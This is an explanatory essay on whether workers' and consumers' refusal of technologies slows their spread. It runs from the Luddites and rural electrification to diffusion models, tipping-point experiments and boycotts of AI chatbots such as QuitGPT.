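# Does refusing a technology at work slow its spread? The record from the Luddites to AI tools

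## What refusing a technology means and how a delay can be measured

Technology refusal means choosing not to use a technology that one could use, or that an employer asks one to use. The Luddites, English textile workers who broke machinery in the 1810s, are the best-known objectors to a technology at work. American farm families turned down electric stoves in the 1930s, and some employees now decline to use generative AI, software that produces text, code or images on request. Many people who refuse a technology hope to slow its spread. The historical record is incomplete on whether refusal ever does this, and how.

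How much a refusal slows a technology's spread depends largely on who refuses. In September 2026 the University of Kentucky agreed that one research administrator, David Durman, need not use AI, which he said conflicted with his humanist beliefs. Mollman (2026) reported in *Can you get a religious exemption from using AI at work?* that the university had only encouraged its staff to use AI. The agreement therefore removed at most one possible user. A union that gets a hospital to stop a rollout keeps the tool off every ward. Unions also make deals that set terms for AI without keeping it out, and these still affect far more people than Durman's agreement did. Nurses at Allegheny General Hospital won limits on AI in a new contract, according to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Pittsburgh nurses win AI guiderails as use of the technology soars* (2026). At Kaiser Permanente, a large American health-care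 provider, an alliance of unions negotiated a say in decisions about AI, as described in MIT Sloan's *What employers can learn from Kaiser Permanente’s AI labor deal*.

Refusal is one kind of non-use, which means not using a technology for any reason, including lack of time, access, skill or need. A nurse who never opens a scheduling tool because nobody gave her a login is a non-user. If she has a login and decides not to use the tool, she is refusing it. Her refusal is individual if she acts on her own, and organised if many people agree on it through a union, a professional body or an informal pact.

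Adoption is a person's or organisation's decision to start using a technology. Deployment is putting it into working use across an organisation or a field. A hospital can sign a contract for a tool in January and still have almost no wards using it in December, and staff who had no part in the purchase may have a good deal of influence over how deployment goes in those months. Withdrawal is the removal of a system that people had begun to use.

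Delay is the extra time a technology takes to reach a given level of use, compared with what would have happened without the refusal. Let T₁(u) be the date when use reaches level u, say half of all wards, and T₀(u) the date when it would have reached that level if nobody had refused. The delay is T₁(u) − T₀(u). It can vary with the level. For example, a refusal might hold up the first few wards for a year and the last few not at all. Nobody can observe T₀(u), so anyone measuring delay has to estimate it, and most claims about delay run into problems at this step.

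### From non-users to resistance

In *Non-Users Also Matter*, the sociologist of technology Sally Wyatt (2003) argued against treating people who don't use the internet simply as future users. Researchers who studied new technologies had long concentrated on users and tended to treat everyone else this way. Wyatt sorted non-users by whether they had ever been online and whether they had a choice. Resisters have never used the internet and do not want to. Rejecters used it and gave it up. The excluded never had the means to get online, and the expelled lost their access against their will.

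Only resisters and rejecters refuse a technology, so counting all non-users overstates refusal, possibly by a lot. The scheme fits workplaces less well in one respect, because an employee can open a tool once a week to satisfy a manager and otherwise ignore it. Ian Miles and Graham Thomas, studying consumer electronics, had ranked this kind of partial refusal on a scale that included reluctant purchase, infrequent use and partial use, with outright refusal at the far end.

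Their ranking appeared in a collection edited by the social psychologist Martin Bauer, who wanted to move the discussion from why people resist to what their resistance does. He complained that managers and engineers treated resistance as a defect in the person resisting, as irrational or at best understandable but futile. In *Resistance to new technology and its effects on nuclear power, information technology*, Bauer (1995) compared resistance to acute pain, which draws a person's attention to a problem and makes them change what they are doing. On this view, resistance does the same for the people introducing a technology, who may then revise a project they would otherwise have pushed through.

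Bauer distinguished resistance from avoidance by its purpose. Not buying a product is resistance if the person is deliberately boycotting it, and avoidance if they never got round to buying it. But he conceded that unplanned avoidance can have the same effect on a project as deliberate resistance. He also described a case between the lone resister and the organised group, in which large numbers of people resist without coordinating and their actions add up. Under the definitions above, these are individual refusals, however many there are. Bauer thought resistance to computers was mostly of this kind, and weaker than resistance to nuclear power. One reason he gave is that a country either builds a nuclear plant or doesn't, while people can use as much or as little computing as they like, so their objections are less concentrated.

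The pain analogy has a weakness. It makes resistance useful to the innovator, who remains the one deciding what to do about the signal. The historian Ronald Kline preferred to think of resistance as a form of negotiation, in which users hold something that promoters want, namely their custom. His evidence came from the American countryside. In 1930 only 13 percent of the country's roughly six million farms had electricity. The Rural Electrification Administration, a federal agency founded in 1935, lent money to co-operatives that built power lines, and by 1954 the figure was 93 percent. Kline (2002), in *Resisting Development, Reinventing Modernity*, found a great deal of resistance behind this success, of three kinds:

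- Some people opposed the lines themselves. An Illinois woman stood over a freshly dug hole with a shotgun to keep a crew from setting a pole in it.
- Far more people declined to buy. In 1940, 33 percent of the agency's new customers owned a refrigerator, against 56 percent of all American homes with electricity. Radios, on the other hand, sold as well on the farm as anywhere.
- People who did buy often ignored the instructions. Families switched their refrigerators off for the winter, or went back to kerosene lamps once they had used up the electricity covered by the minimum monthly bill.

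Manufacturers gave way on some of this. Farm women kept their coal and wood stoves because the stoves also heated the kitchen and the washing water, so appliance makers sold a combined model, with a coal or wood side for winter and an electric side for summer. Telephone companies tried to stop rural subscribers from listening in and chatting on party lines, which several households shared. AT&T eventually gave up and designed a farm telephone that would work with that many people on the line.

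This is good evidence that users changed products, since a particular habit led to a particular design, but much weaker evidence that they delayed electrification. Most farms without power in 1930 had no line to join, so Wyatt would class their owners as excluded. Money also mattered, because an electric range used about five times as much electricity a month as a refrigerator. Kline answers that prosperous families also held back, and some did, but a few of those in Kansas were waiting for their gasoline generators to wear out. Even the refrigerator gap is hard to interpret, because the families in the agency's surveys had had power for only about eight to nineteen months on average and could keep food cool in springs and cellars.

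### Refusal as a professional practice

Wyatt, Bauer and Kline describe what people did, while the education researchers Shah, Stroupe and colleagues argue in their 2026 essay *Refusing Educational Technology* that professionals should be more willing to refuse technology. They object to what they call critical optimism, the practice of listing a technology's harms and then recommending it anyway. One of their examples is a university syllabus that accuses AI companies of outright theft of labour and, a few lines later, encourages students to use their products. They ask what purpose the criticism serves if refusal is never an option.

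They define refusal as blocking a technology's entry, to protect a place and its people, where one can reasonably expect more harm than good. They list three forms:

- Curricular refusal is teaching against a technology, including teaching students that not using it is a legitimate choice.
- Bureaucratic refusal is side-stepping an order from above. A teacher whose district required her to attend training sponsored by an AI company joined other teachers and university researchers to investigate whether the tool solved any problem they had.
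- Administrative refusal belongs to the people who run schools. A superintendent can run a small pilot instead of signing a long contract, and a school board can demand independent, peer-reviewed evidence before buying.

Their main argument is about the burden of proof. Medicine tests new drugs for years before patients get them, while schools install technology before evaluating it, though children bear the risk. The comparison seems to support administrative refusal better than the other two kinds, because in medicine regulators hold up an unproven drug for everyone. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that refusers may face a reprimand or lose their jobs, and they accept that it is nearly impossible to stop generative AI from spreading through society. They argue that refusal is legitimate but do not measure its effects.

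Many people refuse a technology without trying to stop its spread. McElroy (2026), in *Media quiteracy and the role of AI refusal in information literacy programs*, describes American librarians who teach the public how to opt out of AI. McElroy says refusal can be a temporary break, and that teaching it lets people explore non-use and choose for themselves. Downes and Mines, in *There’s nothing irrational about resisting AI*, argue that efficiency cannot replace the value of effort, because effort develops a person's abilities and shows other people that one cares, and because many people think it morally better to do the work than to avoid it. Someone who wants to become a painter gains little from a machine that makes pictures quickly. Durman refused on grounds of integrity, saying that AI was "undercutting my ability to be a moral actor" (quoted in the headline of TechRadar's *Kentucky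 man wins first ever religious exemption against using AI at work*). A refusal made for reasons like these succeeds once the person does the work unaided, even if it does not slow the technology's spread.

### Outcomes, levels and the need for a comparison

A refusal meant to affect a technology can have no effect, delay the technology, narrow its use, lead to a redesign or lead to its withdrawal. Farm families narrowed the use of electricity when they took electric light and the radio but went on cooking with wood, and the combined stove was a redesign. Some cases don't fit neatly into one category. Austria built a nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, held a referendum on it in 1978 and mothballed it before it had produced any electricity. Because the station never operated, the case is best treated as a delay that never ended. One outcome can also follow another, and a redesign that meets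 the objectors' complaint may well make the technology spread faster than before.

Each outcome can occur at four levels: one worker, one workplace, one field, or the development of the technology itself. Success at one level doesn't always lead to success at the next. A teacher who refuses an AI lesson planner reduces her own use to zero but may change nothing at her school. Bauer noted that resistance often relocates a technology, since a company that meets opposition in one region can build in another. The first region then gets the technology years late, while the field as a whole gets it on time. A refusal affects development only if it changes what the makers build or how fast they build it, as the refusal of rural telephone users did with AT&T. For AI, that would mean developers training their models later or differently, a much larger change than a hospital buying a product a year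 late.

At any of these levels, slow adoption by itself is weak evidence of refusal, because the technology may cost too much or work badly. Shah and colleagues point out that when a classroom technology fails, people usually blame resistant teachers, though its designers often ignored how classrooms work. Some researchers who study how innovations spread make the problem worse by inferring more resistance the later and slower the uptake. They cannot then cite resistance as the cause of the slowness, because they assumed it at the start.

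Nuclear power shows how hard it is to estimate T₀(u). The world produced about half as much nuclear electricity in 1990 as forecasters had projected in 1977, and researchers have used such shortfalls to measure the effect of protest. But a forecast is a poor substitute for T₀(u). The forecasts of the 1950s and 1960s were too optimistic, and a programme can miss an unrealistic target even without protests. Cost is the obvious rival explanation, since by 1980 a unit of nuclear electricity cost 571 percent of its 1968 level. Yet Bauer attributes part of that rise to protesters, whose scrutiny pushed safety standards higher than the industry had planned. If so, resistance worked partly by raising costs, and an analyst who subtracts the whole effect of cost will also subtract some of the effect of resistance.

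It is usually better to measure a delay against similar places than against a plan. Suppose a hospital intends to have an AI tool on every ward by January, but its nurses refuse to use it and the tool reaches the last ward in September, eight months late. If similar hospitals where nobody refused ran five months late on the same tool, the refusal probably accounts for about three of the eight months.

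Even this estimate can be wrong in at least two ways. Nurses may be more likely to refuse the tool where it works worst, in which case the hospital would have adopted it later than its neighbours anyway. And if the vendor responds to the dispute by moving its installers to the other hospitals, those hospitals will adopt the tool sooner, and the gap will overstate how much the refusal delayed adoption across the field.

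Often there is no comparable hospital. The best remaining evidence is then a dated record, such as minutes or a letter, in which a manager postpones the tool and gives the refusal as the reason. This evidence can also be unreliable, because a manager whose expensive tool doesn't work has an incentive to blame the staff.

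## How much one refusal can subtract

Good comparisons between workplaces are scarce, but a mathematical model can give a rough idea of how large a delay to expect. The model calculates T₀(u), the date when use would have reached a given level u if nobody had refused, and then how far that date moves when some people refuse.

The usual model of how a product spreads comes from the marketing scholar Frank Bass. Bass (1969), in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables*, assumed that the timing of a person's first purchase depends on how many people have already bought, and he tested the idea on eleven consumer durables. Langrené, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The dynamics of innovation diffusion*, write the model as

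dx/dt = (p + qx)(1 − x)

Here x is the share of people who have adopted the product by time t, and 1 − x is the share who haven't. The rate at which people adopt regardless of what others do is p. The strength of imitation is q, so non-users become more likely to adopt as x grows. Adoption starts slowly, speeds up as there are more users to copy, and slows again as the non-users run out.

Now let x be the share of a profession using some tool, and let r be the share who never will. Only the willing can still adopt, so the equation becomes

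dx/dt = (p + qx)(1 − r − x)

The refusers lower the ceiling, since use now levels off at 1 − r. They also weaken imitation. To see this, let y = x/(1 − r), the share of the willing who already use the tool. Substituting gives

dy/dt = (p + q(1 − r)y)(1 − y)

which is the original equation with q(1 − r) in place of q. If a fifth of the profession refuses, a fifth of the colleagues whom a willing person might have copied will never set an example, and imitation is only 80 percent as strong.

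Solving the equation for the time T at which half the whole profession uses the tool gives, for any r below one half,

T(r) = ln[(1 + q/2p)(1 − r)/(½ − r)] / (p + q(1 − r))

With p = 0.03 and q = 0.38 a year, the results are as follows.

| Share who never use the tool | Years until half the profession uses it | Delay in years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6 | 0 |
| 10% | 7.5 | 1.0 |
| 20% | 8.9 | 2.4 |
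| 30% | 11.0 | 4.4 |
| 40% | 14.7 | 8.1 |
| 50% | never | no limit |

When 20 percent refuse, the lower ceiling and the weaker imitation each account for roughly half of the delay. The delay is much shorter early on, and a tenth of the profession is using the tool only about seven months later than if no one refused.

In a profession of 100,000, one refuser makes r equal to 0.00001 and delays the halfway point by about 45 minutes. A one-month delay takes about 1,000 refusers, or one percent of the profession.

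These illustrative values of p and q are typical of consumer products, but an AI tool in a hospital could spread much faster or slower. *Product Adoption and Diffusion*, a guide to marketing research, lists average values of p from 0.0007 to 0.03 and of q from 0.38 to 0.53. With the lowest p and the highest q, half the profession uses the tool after 12.5 years, and one refuser delays that by about 76 minutes. The exact figure is unreliable, but it is hard to get a delay of months with any plausible parameters.

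Langrené and colleagues describe a version of the model that accounts for people who try the tool and then give it up, whom Wyatt called rejecters. It subtracts μx, where μ is the rate at which users quit. With the parameters above, use levels off at about 88 percent if one user in twenty quits each year and quitters are as easy to win over as people who have never used the tool.

### How well the model fits professionals

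Doctors' prescriptions are one of the better tests of whether the model applies to professional work. Dunn, Braithwaite and colleagues (2012), in *Nation-scale adoption of new medicines by doctors*, fitted it to 803 million Australian prescriptions for 103 medicines and found a close fit. The median medicine took 8.2 years to reach 95 percent of its maximum monthly prescriptions, though the times ranged from under a year to more than 23 years. Imitation was the stronger force (q was larger than p) for 84 of the medicines.

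If a tool spreads without any imitation, one person's refusal has no effect on when anyone else adopts it. So it matters whether those 84 medicines spread by doctors copying each other. A close fit doesn't show that they did, because falling prices or accumulating evidence could produce a similar S-shaped curve. Dunn and colleagues caution that the split between the two groups does not help to predict which new medicines will spread quickly.

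The model has other limits. *The Bass Model*, written for marketing students by Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn, describes several of them. Most of the data behind the model come from products that succeeded, so forecasts based on them leave out the chance of failure. The basic version also assumes that everyone can come into contact with everyone else, and that this contact can only encourage adoption.

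For refusal, the last two assumptions matter most. In the model, a refuser who keeps quiet has the same effect as one who argues against the tool at every staff meeting, and a trainee has the same effect as a professor whom half the department copies. A crude correction is to count the people a refuser persuades. If she persuades ten colleagues never to use the tool, she causes about eight hours of delay instead of 45 minutes. To matter across a profession, she would have to persuade hundreds, or the people she persuaded would have to persuade others.

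### When one person tips a group

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) describes chain reactions of this kind. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. In Granovetter's example, 100 people are in a square where a riot might start. Their thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each number. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, and the person with threshold 1 joins in. Then the person with threshold 2 joins them, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

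Granovetter then replaced the person whose threshold was 1 with someone whose threshold was 2. The first rioter still breaks the window, but nobody is willing to be second, so the riot ends with one person. A newspaper would probably report a radical mob in the first case and a lone troublemaker in the second, even though the two crowds are almost identical.

He thought the same reasoning applied to strikes, and expected teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds than teachers with it. Refusing a tool at work is also riskier for one of two refusers than for one of fifty. A nurse who will refuse as soon as one colleague has done so could determine whether there is a single refuser or a hundred. Thresholds can also apply to adoption. If staff wait to try a tool until they see colleagues using it, and the person who would have been its second user refuses, the tool may never catch on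 in that workplace.

One person matters this much here because thresholds are spread perfectly evenly, which is contrived, and Granovetter showed that chance easily upsets that pattern. If crowds of 100 form at random in a city where thresholds are evenly spread, 37 percent of them will contain nobody with a threshold of 0. Another 14 percent will contain one such person but nobody with a threshold of 1 to join in next. More than half of the crowds therefore produce at most one rioter.

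Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, found that much of this sensitivity disappears once people are a little unpredictable. In their simulations, people usually followed their thresholds but sometimes acted too early or held back, with an average error rate of about 3 percent. In groups of 100, with thresholds scattered around an average of 25, only a quarter of the groups ended with nearly everyone taking part when everyone followed their threshold exactly. With the errors, practically all of them did, because someone eventually acted early where the spread would otherwise have stalled. In groups of ten, however, the outcome was almost as hard to predict as it was without errors.

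This suggests that one person's refusal is much more likely to be decisive on a ward or a news desk than across a profession. The inference is tentative, because both papers study imaginary crowds, and real thresholds are hard to observe. A manager who sees one worker refuse can't tell whether that worker is alone or whether thirty others would join if a second person refused.

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) studied a related question, how large a determined minority has to be to change what everyone else does. They recruited 194 people online and put them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, software paired people at random and showed both partners a picture of a face. Each typed a name for it, earning money if the names matched and losing money if they didn't. They saw only their own choice and their partner's.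 Every group soon settled on one name.

The researchers then added confederates to each group who kept using a new name whatever their partners did. They ran the groups in five pairs, with confederates making up less than 25 percent of one group and 25 percent or more of the other. All five smaller minorities failed, and by the last round an average of only 6 percent of the other members were using the new name. All five larger minorities, which ranged from 25 to 31 percent, won over most of their group. The largest minority to fail was 21 percent, so the tipping point lay between 21 and 25 percent.

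In one pair of groups, the one that succeeded had just one more confederate than the one that failed. That person made the difference only because the others were already there. In a profession of 100,000, a quarter would be 25,000 people, and the person who completes that quarter has no way of knowing it. Centola and colleagues also say that 25 percent is not a universal figure, and in their model it changes with how many past encounters people remember.

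A naming game leaves out most of what makes refusal at work difficult. One name for a face is as good as another, whereas an AI tool may save a nurse an hour a day whether or not her colleagues use it. The players earned money only by matching their partners, so they had good reason to switch once the new name became common. The confederates were following instructions and had no salary to lose, while a real refuser may give in when her manager complains. No player could choose a name for the whole group. The closest workplace equivalent is probably a shared tool, such as a messaging system, which is of little use to one person if the others won't use it. The game is much less like private use of a chatbot to draft letters.

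### What a cancelled subscription takes away

People can also refuse as customers, hoping to reduce AI companies' revenue. Each cancelled purchase may reduce total sales by less than one, because if enough people stop buying, the price may fall and others may buy more.

Economists describe these responses with elasticities. The elasticity of supply, E_S, is the percentage by which sellers cut output when the price falls by 1 percent. The elasticity of demand, E_D, written here as a positive number, is the percentage by which buyers increase their purchases. Suppose customers cancel C purchases out of a total of Q, and the price then falls by a small fraction f. Sellers supply E_S·f·Q fewer units, and the remaining buyers take E_D·f·Q more. For the market to balance, the extra purchases and the cut in output must together equal C, so f = C/[Q(E_S + E_D)]. The fall in total sales is therefore

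C × E_S/(E_S + E_D)

If supply and demand are equally elastic, two cancelled purchases reduce total sales by one. If sellers will supply any amount at a fixed price, each cancellation reduces sales by one. If output is fixed, cancellations don't reduce sales and only lower the price for other buyers. The formula applies to small changes in a competitive market, so it is at best a rough guide to an industry with a few large sellers.

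A few cancellations won't change the posted price of a chatbot subscription, so in the short run each one probably removes close to a whole sale. Over several years the effect could be weaker. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all of it for computing capacity and related infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). A company that has to pay for computers even when they are idle has a reason to cut prices or loosen usage limits to keep them in use, and either would attract other users.

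Suppose, generously, that nobody takes the refusers' place. If 100,000 people each cancel a subscription at an assumed $2,400 a year, the companies lose $240 million annually. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined annualised revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, at $105 billion in August 2026. By November it was about $151 billion, based on the figures of $81 billion for Anthropic and roughly $70 billion for OpenAI in *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard* (Parekh, 2026). The loss would be about 0.16 percent of the November total, which is approximate because the two companies count sales through cloud providers differently.

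The loss is even smaller when compared with the companies' growth. Between the start of 2026 and August, the two companies' annualised revenue rose by $75 billion, or more than $300 million a day. The 100,000 cancellations would set them back by less than one day. Revenue and the investment it attracts pay for the computers on which companies build new models, so lost revenue could in principle slow AI development, but the effect of a loss this small would be very hard to detect in the companies' plans.

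### The QuitGPT boycott

QuitGPT, the best-known consumer boycott of a chatbot, began in early February 2026. Its organisers objected to donations by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and to the American immigration agency's use of an OpenAI model to screen job applicants. The boycott grew after OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon.

Nobody appears to have published an independent measurement of QuitGPT's effect on subscriptions. The organisers' count rose quickly, from more than 17,000 pledges in TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* to over 700,000 in Tom's Guide's *700,000 users are ditching ChatGPT*. If all 700,000 had cancelled a $20-a-month plan, OpenAI would have lost $168 million a year, about 0.8 percent of the roughly $21 billion a year it was earning at the start of 2026, based on figures in You and Bye.

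Later counts are harder to use. The organisers claimed 2.5 million participants, which FOX 4 News' *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* describes as covering people who had cancelled, pledged to stop using ChatGPT or shared news of the boycott. Even if all of them had been weekly users and had left, ChatGPT would have lost under 0.3 percent of its more than 900 million weekly users. A commenter in the forum discussion *Bregman makes a strong case for boycotting ChatGPT* noted that the campaign's website seemed to count anyone who ticked any of several boxes. The commenter also wondered whether giving up the free version might help OpenAI by reducing its computing costs, although investors might lose confidence if its user numbers fell.

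There is better evidence that people switched. Downloads of Claude quadrupled in ten days during the boycott, and its paid subscribers had more than doubled since the start of the year, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*. Some of that growth would have happened anyway, since Anthropic was already expanding fast. Any growth the boycott did cause moved revenue from one AI company to another, and the industry as a whole lost little or nothing.

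This is a problem for the historian Rutger Bregman's case for QuitGPT. He argued that boycotts work when they are narrow and easy, citing the 1977 Nestlé boycott. Leaving ChatGPT is easy because people can download a similar product, so the boycott may well punish OpenAI, as intended, without reducing anyone's use of AI. In September 2026 the AI critic Gary Marcus called for a broader boycott in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*. People who joined it couldn't switch to a rival chatbot, but they would also have to give up much more.

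### When the employer decides

All of these calculations assume that people adopt a technology individually. That is reasonable for refrigerators and private chatbot subscriptions, but at work the employer often decides. A hospital buys a tool for all its wards, and some employers order their staff to use AI. A nurse who refuses to use the tool can't cancel the contract, and if the hospital pays a flat fee, her refusal may not reduce its bill.

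Suppose the 100,000 people in the earlier example work for 500 employers of equal size, and that employers adopt the tool and imitate one another as individuals do in the Bass model. One employer that never adopts the tool then delays the halfway point by about six days, 200 times the delay caused by one person in that example. An employee's refusal adds to the delay only if it changes her employer's decision, in which case it causes all six days.

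## Breaking machines: the Luddites and the Swing rioters

An employee who refuses to work a machine leaves it for someone else to operate. Machine-breakers tried to change the employer's decision to use the machine by making it expensive and dangerous to own. The two best-known campaigns took place in England. The Luddites, who signed their threats with the name of an imaginary leader, Ned Ludd, broke textile machinery in three regions in 1811 and 1812, and smaller outbreaks continued until early 1817. In 1830 farm labourers and village craftsmen attacked threshing machines across much of southern England in the name of Captain Swing, who was also imaginary.

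Both campaigns relied on organised force. Randall (2006), in *Engines of Mischief*, describes an attack near Huddersfield after which the leader called a roll and each man answered to a number instead of his name. Before an attack, the machine breakers often sent a threatening letter with a demand and a deadline. Hobsbawm (1952), in *The machine breakers*, called much of this "collective bargaining by riot", and thought it suited trades in which people worked in scattered cottages and had no strike fund. Strikers in such trades could not easily stop others from taking over their work, but breaking a machine kept anyone from using it until the owner repaired it.

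The threat can be written as a simple condition. Let S be the amount a machine saves its owner in a year compared with hand labour, after interest and repairs. Let a be the chance of an attack in that year, and L the loss an attack would cause, including damage to buildings and stock. Keeping the machine pays only if

S > aL

In April 1812 a crowd did about £700 of damage to Joseph Foster's mill at Horbury in Yorkshire. If a similar mill had a one-in-ten chance of such an attack each year, its machines had to save at least £70 a year to be worth keeping. A threat should therefore work best against machines that save their owners little. Hobsbawm thought many machines were like this, because new machines rarely paid well at first and most employers bought them only to avoid being undercut. An owner can reduce the risk with walls and guards, which cost less per machine in a large mill than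 in a small workshop.

### Stocking frames in the Midlands

The first Luddites were framework knitters in Nottinghamshire, Derbyshire and Leicestershire. They made stockings on hand-operated frames, which most of them rented, and merchants called hosiers paid them by the piece. Hobsbawm maintained that they broke frames, old or new, because frames were the property whose loss would hurt their employers most, not because they were targeting new machinery.

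Randall's account mostly supports this. The knitters complained mainly about wide frames. Workers had long used these without dispute to make pantaloons and other goods, but some hosiers had begun using them to make "cut-ups", cheap stockings cut from flat cloth and sewn up the back. Women and apprentices could make cut-ups with little training. The knitters thought cut-ups would ruin the trade's reputation and lower pay, and they believed that a royal charter outlawed them. When attackers broke into a house at Bulwell in November 1811, they smashed the wide frames and the furniture but left the standard frames alone. Later that month Luddites were also breaking frames whose owners paid reduced rates.

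The campaign began mildly in early 1811, when knitters removed the jack-wires from frames making cut-ups, which stopped the frames without lasting damage. The hosiers would not compromise, and in March a crowd at Arnold broke fifty frames. Within about two weeks a meeting of hosiers recommended paying the old prices for properly made stockings. This agreement held over the summer but collapsed as trade worsened. The hosiers offered new concessions in November, but nobody could make the whole trade observe them, and hosiers who ignored them could undercut those who paid.

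By February 1812 the Midlands Luddites had destroyed about 1,000 of the region's 25,000 frames, according to Horn's *Machine-breaking in England and France during the Age of Revolution* (2005). Horn counts higher wages and a halt to cut-ups among their short-lived successes. The knitters then asked Parliament to regulate the trade, but the House of Lords rejected their bill. The Luddites had interrupted one use of an existing machine, and only for months.

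### Shearing frames in Yorkshire

In Yorkshire the dispute was about new machines. Croppers finished woollen cloth by raising its nap and cutting it level with heavy hand shears. The gig mill mechanized the raising, and the shearing frame mechanized the cutting. Croppers had relied on old laws to keep gig mills out, but Parliament repealed those laws in 1809. By then shearing frames had begun to appear around Huddersfield. Randall thinks they spread slowly, partly because owners feared retaliation.

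Large manufacturers adopted shearing frames first. William Horsfall installed them at his mill in 1807, and William Cartwright followed from 1809. When trade slumped, the small master dressers, who finished cloth in their own workshops, could not match the large mills' costs and reluctantly bought frames too. Luddite attacks began in February 1812 and concentrated on these workshops, which were too scattered to protect. One owner, James Brook, took his new frame apart, hoping to be left alone, but the Luddites smashed it anyway and spared his hand shears. By early April most small masters who had bought frames had dismantled them or lost them.

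The owners of large mills were much harder to intimidate. Cartwright had fortified his mill at Rawfolds and had soldiers sleeping there. When a large party of Luddites attacked on 12 April, he and the soldiers drove them off with gunfire, and two attackers died of their wounds. About two weeks later, gunmen murdered Horsfall, who had mounted cannon at his own mill.

Small masters did not try to put their frames back, while the frames in the fortified mills kept running. The croppers had therefore delayed mechanisation in the workshops, but a small master without a frame still had to match Cartwright's prices. The attacks may even have helped the most mechanised firms by disabling rivals that had just begun to catch up.

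### Power looms in Lancashire

Lancashire and Cheshire weavers attacked steam-powered looms, which threatened to replace weaving at home. Their campaign overlapped with food riots and radical politics, and some crowds were very large. At Middleton, defenders of Daniel Burton's factory killed five people, and the crowd returned the next day and destroyed his house. The firm soon announced it would stop using its looms, reportedly because its insurers would not cover the losses. On 24 April 1812, rioters burned down a mill at Westhoughton that held about 170 looms.

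One factory had burned and another had stopped weaving, but the industry made no concessions to the weavers on power looms. Fourteen years later, in 1826, Lancashire crowds attacked 21 factories and smashed 1,000 looms, by Horn's count. The earlier attacks cannot have kept power looms out for long if there were so many to destroy by then.

The economist Alessandro Nuvolari, whom Horn cites, argues that the burning of a Manchester factory in the early 1790s was the main reason power looms spread so late. The factory housed some of the first of these looms. But Randall describes the looms of that period as unsuccessful, and says that even a loom for coarse calico became economically viable only by 1811. Manufacturers would probably have waited for a better loom even if the factory had survived.

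### Soldiers, trials and executions

The government sent an army, which Hobsbawm puts at 12,000 men, more than Wellington took to the Iberian Peninsula in 1808. Randall gives about 7,000 around Manchester, 4,000 in the Midlands and nearly 2,000 in Yorkshire, and cites an estimate of perhaps 35,000 including local militia. The commander in the north, General Maitland, marched his troops through Manchester for three days to display their numbers. He also recruited spies, and a mobile unit hunted Luddites across the hills at night.

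Parliament made frame-breaking a capital crime in early 1812. The maximum penalty had previously been fourteen years' transportation to a penal colony. Nottingham's town clerk had warned that the change would backfire, because his informants refused to give evidence that might get a man hanged. The next Nottingham assizes convicted only five Luddites, all under the older law because their offences predated the new one. Courts elsewhere were harsher, and Horn reports that they hanged more than thirty Luddites in 1812 and 1813.

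Machine-breaking had largely ended in all three regions by late April 1812, months before the mass hangings of January 1813. The hangings therefore do not explain why the attacks stopped, though they may have discouraged later campaigns. By April, large numbers of troops were arriving in the disturbed districts, and the large factories were too well defended to attack. In terms of the condition above, the state lowered *a* at public expense, so an owner could keep a machine that would have been unprofitable if he had had to hire his own guards.

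The government had not always taken the employers' side. When weavers in the west of England rioted in 1726 and 1727, it criticised the employers for provoking them and encouraged talks, and Parliament approved an agreement that gave the weavers most of what they wanted. Hobsbawm concluded that innovating manufacturers later got their way through the state, although most public opinion was against them. If he is right, the Luddites' failure is poor evidence of what the same campaign would have achieved under a neutral government.

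### Where machines arrived late

The best evidence of a long delay comes from woollen workers in the west of England. Wiltshire's shearmen finished cloth, as croppers did in Yorkshire. During three months of agitation in 1802 they burned hayricks and barns, cut down employers' trees and destroyed mills. Petitioners in 1816, quoted by Hobsbawm, recalled that during the war with France "there was no giggs nor Frames at Trowbridge", and complained that the machines were now increasing every day. Horn also writes that the gig mill returned to the region after 1815.

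In Yorkshire, shearing frames were appearing around Huddersfield by the time of parliamentary inquiries in 1803 and 1806, and Horsfall had his by 1807, roughly a decade before the first frames reached Trowbridge. The delay caused by the shearmen's campaign could be longer than this gap, because fear of the croppers was slowing adoption in Yorkshire too, or shorter, because the two regions differed in other ways. In his earlier book *Before the Luddites*, as Horn summarises it, Randall argued that the nature of the local community determined how people received a machine and how they could protest. Employers in one region might therefore have waited longer than those in the other even without any violence.

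The west of England was also losing business to Yorkshire throughout these years, and a declining industry has less reason to buy machines. The delay may have caused some of the decline, if customers went to the region with lower costs. In that case, the shearmen kept machines out of Trowbridge for years but delayed their spread through the country's woollen industry as a whole by much less.

Horn's other strong case is Leicester, where manufacturers seem to have avoided mechanised spinning for a generation after a crowd attacked spinning machinery in 1787. Hobsbawm mentions that fear of the weavers supposedly kept machines out of Norwich, but this is closer to a reputation than a measured effect.

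The economic historians David Landes and Joel Mokyr doubt that direct action by workers slowed mechanisation at all. Horn replies that most historians find a substantial effect, though the successes he lists are local and mostly temporary. The two sides are partly discussing different scales, since machines could be delayed for ten years in one Wiltshire town without visibly delaying British industrialisation. Hobsbawm himself thought machine-breaking plainly could not hold up industrial capitalism as a whole.

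Hobsbawm attributes the greater success of some groups largely to skill and timing. Shearmen were highly skilled and well organised, and they kept much of their control over the labour market even after some of the work had been mechanised. An employer who bought a frame still needed them. Their skill also protected them from informers because, as Randall notes, only another cloth dresser could pass as one of them.

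Most other workers missed their chance to resist. Employers tended to install machines in good times, when jobs were plentiful and opposition was hard to organise. By the time a slump came, employers had recruited new people to run the machines. The old hand workers could still attack their competitors, but they could no longer put pressure on employers by withholding their labour. Workers also offered little resistance to machines that did not threaten their position. Coal hewers accepted many new devices, and printers raised little opposition to power presses after 1815, though they later fought over typesetting machines.

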